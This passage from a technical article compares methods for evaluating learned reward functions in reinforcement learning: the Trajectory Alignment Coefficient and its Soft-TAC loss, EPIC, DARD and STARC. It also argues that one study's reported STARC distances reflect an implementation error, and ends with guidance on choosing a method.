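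Changing the crash penalty to 100 lowers the risky car's average to −1 and raises TAC to 1. But a car that crashes on one trip in twenty would still average 4.5 and score higher than the parked car. As with a noise series, a perfect TAC applies only to the behaviour in the list. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking trajectories that differ in kind, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

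In a study of TAC, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the inconsistencies of a human ranking.

A second study used human judgements and a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The preferences came from one person, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials for the six practitioners who had seen TAC scores, and in 20% for the five who had not. These groups are so small that one more success in the second would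 have doubled its average. That group's standard error was also 20 points, about the largest possible for five people with that average, so one of them must have found an almost perfect reward while the other four's policies almost never landed on the pad.

The 2026 study also turns TAC into a training loss, Soft-TAC, which matters for noise series because it is designed for data with wrong labels. D-REX's loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in an answer that contradicts a label, so a few wrong labels can pull hard on the model. Soft-TAC levels off:

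loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns the model gives to two trajectories, y is 1 if the first is preferred and −1 otherwise, and α here sets how sharply the loss reacts. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, rewards learned with Soft-TAC led to average lap times of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the usual loss. On the landing task, the success rates were 70% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

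Soft-TAC can in theory tolerate wrong labels, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong. This condition holds when rollouts from neighbouring noise levels overlap by chance, but it fails when performance starts to rise as noise increases, because most labels for some pairs of levels are then wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, TAC was 1 for each of the first four rewards and −1 for the last, on both tasks. They conclude that pairwise comparisons are too coarse, but every pair they used contrasted an expert with a medium-skill agent, so TAC could only measure whether a reward distinguishes those two. Twelve ranked trajectories of varied quality form 66 pairs, many of them much closer in quality.

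### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a benchmark, the true reward is available, so the tester can compare the two reward functions directly. But very different functions can have the same effect, for instance if one is a doubled or shaped version of the other.

EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced, removes shaping before it compares anything. It replaces each reward R with

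C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping adds a potential to state s, the first term falls by that amount and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the two cancel. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constants. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation r between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − r)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

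A small EPIC distance limits how much a policy that is optimal for one reward can lose under the other. The limit is

16K · ‖R‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ),

where K is at least 1 and grows if the chosen transitions under-represent what the optimal policies do. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 200. Even with K = 1, the bound is below 200 only if the distance is below 0.125, which takes a correlation of about 0.97.

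EPIC can detect errors in a learned reward that don't yet affect a trained policy's score. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

EPIC draws states independently, so it also compares rewards on transitions that can never happen. DARD, a variant from 2022, uses the task's dynamics to restrict the comparison to possible transitions. STARC generalises both. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), STARC removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scales each reward to length 1, and halves the distance between the results so that it lies between 0 and 1. *STARC* (2023) proves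 that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly. Under EPIC, a small distance isn't necessary, since rewards that are far apart may still lead to equally good policies, for instance if actions have no effect in the task. STARC can account for such cases because it uses the dynamics.

### Why STARC seemed to fail on shaping

Under this theory, a reward and its shaped version have a STARC distance of 0. Wang and colleagues report distances of 1.3232 in DoorKey and 0.6745 in HalfCheetah, and conclude that STARC fails to identify the two as equivalent. They also call its scale unbounded.

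The published distances suggest that the implementation is at fault. All ten lie between 0 and 2, the range expected if the program scales the rewards to length 1 but omits the final halving. The DoorKey reward that is constant over all transitions also has an unexpected distance. Such a reward is a form of shaping, so the first step should reduce it to zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) specifies that it then stays at zero instead of being scaled. Its distance from the ground truth should therefore be 0.5, or 1 without the halving, but the published figure is 1.6024.

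Faulty handling of episode ends, which can distort a noise series, could also explain both DoorKey results, because the constant and the shaping would then each leave a remainder. It can't explain the HalfCheetah result, so something else must contribute, such as errors in estimating the averages from samples. Scaling makes such errors worse when the true reward is small compared with the shaping. DoorKey's true reward is zero at every step but the last, so even a small remainder can dominate.

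Anyone who uses these distances can test the program by shaping the true reward with a made-up potential and computing the shaped reward's distance from the original. If that distance isn't close to 0, the other distances are unreliable.

### Which method to use

| Method | Needs | Source of the order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise series | One policy, simulator | More noise is worse | Rollouts |
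| S3RR | Demonstrations, simulator | Harder training gives worse policies | One imitation run per level |
| APEC | Demonstrations, simulator | Much later checkpoints are better | One imitation run |
| PPAC | Good and poor trajectories, simulator | Each update is an improvement | Estimating Q, repeated cloning |
| TAC | Trajectories, someone to rank them | That person's judgement | Ranking time |
| EPIC | Known reward | None needed | Averages over transitions |
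| DARD, STARC | Known reward, dynamics | None needed | The same, using the dynamics |

*When the reward is known*, the tester doesn't need to assume an order of policies. They can run any mixed set of policies, rank them by measured return, and score the reward model against that ranking. STARC is a useful addition in small tasks with known dynamics, and EPIC is useful if the dynamics may change in deployment.

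*With people's preferences*, TAC is the most direct choice, and it works on recorded trajectories without a simulator. As with a noise series, the trajectories in each comparison should start from the same state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can otherwise change the score.

A tester who has demonstrations and a simulator can sensibly start with checkpoints from one imitation run, as long as they compare only checkpoints far apart in training. Adding a series of policies with different levels of action noise takes little extra work and tests the reward model on different mistakes. S3RR is worth its extra training runs mainly when the reward model must recognise behaviour worse than random. If poor trajectories are also available, PPAC has the best published scores, though on only two tasks.

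*Someone with only demonstrations* cannot build any of the policy series, because all of them require running new policies. They can still rank the demonstrations if those vary in quality.

*With a simulator alone*, the tester can train agents briefly on several different rewards and have someone rank a dozen of their rollouts.

Human ranking can also check the order that another method produces. A series of five policies has only ten pairs, so a person can compare videos of every pair in well under an hour. If the person consistently prefers the policy placed lower in the series, the tester should correct the order before using it to score any reward model.
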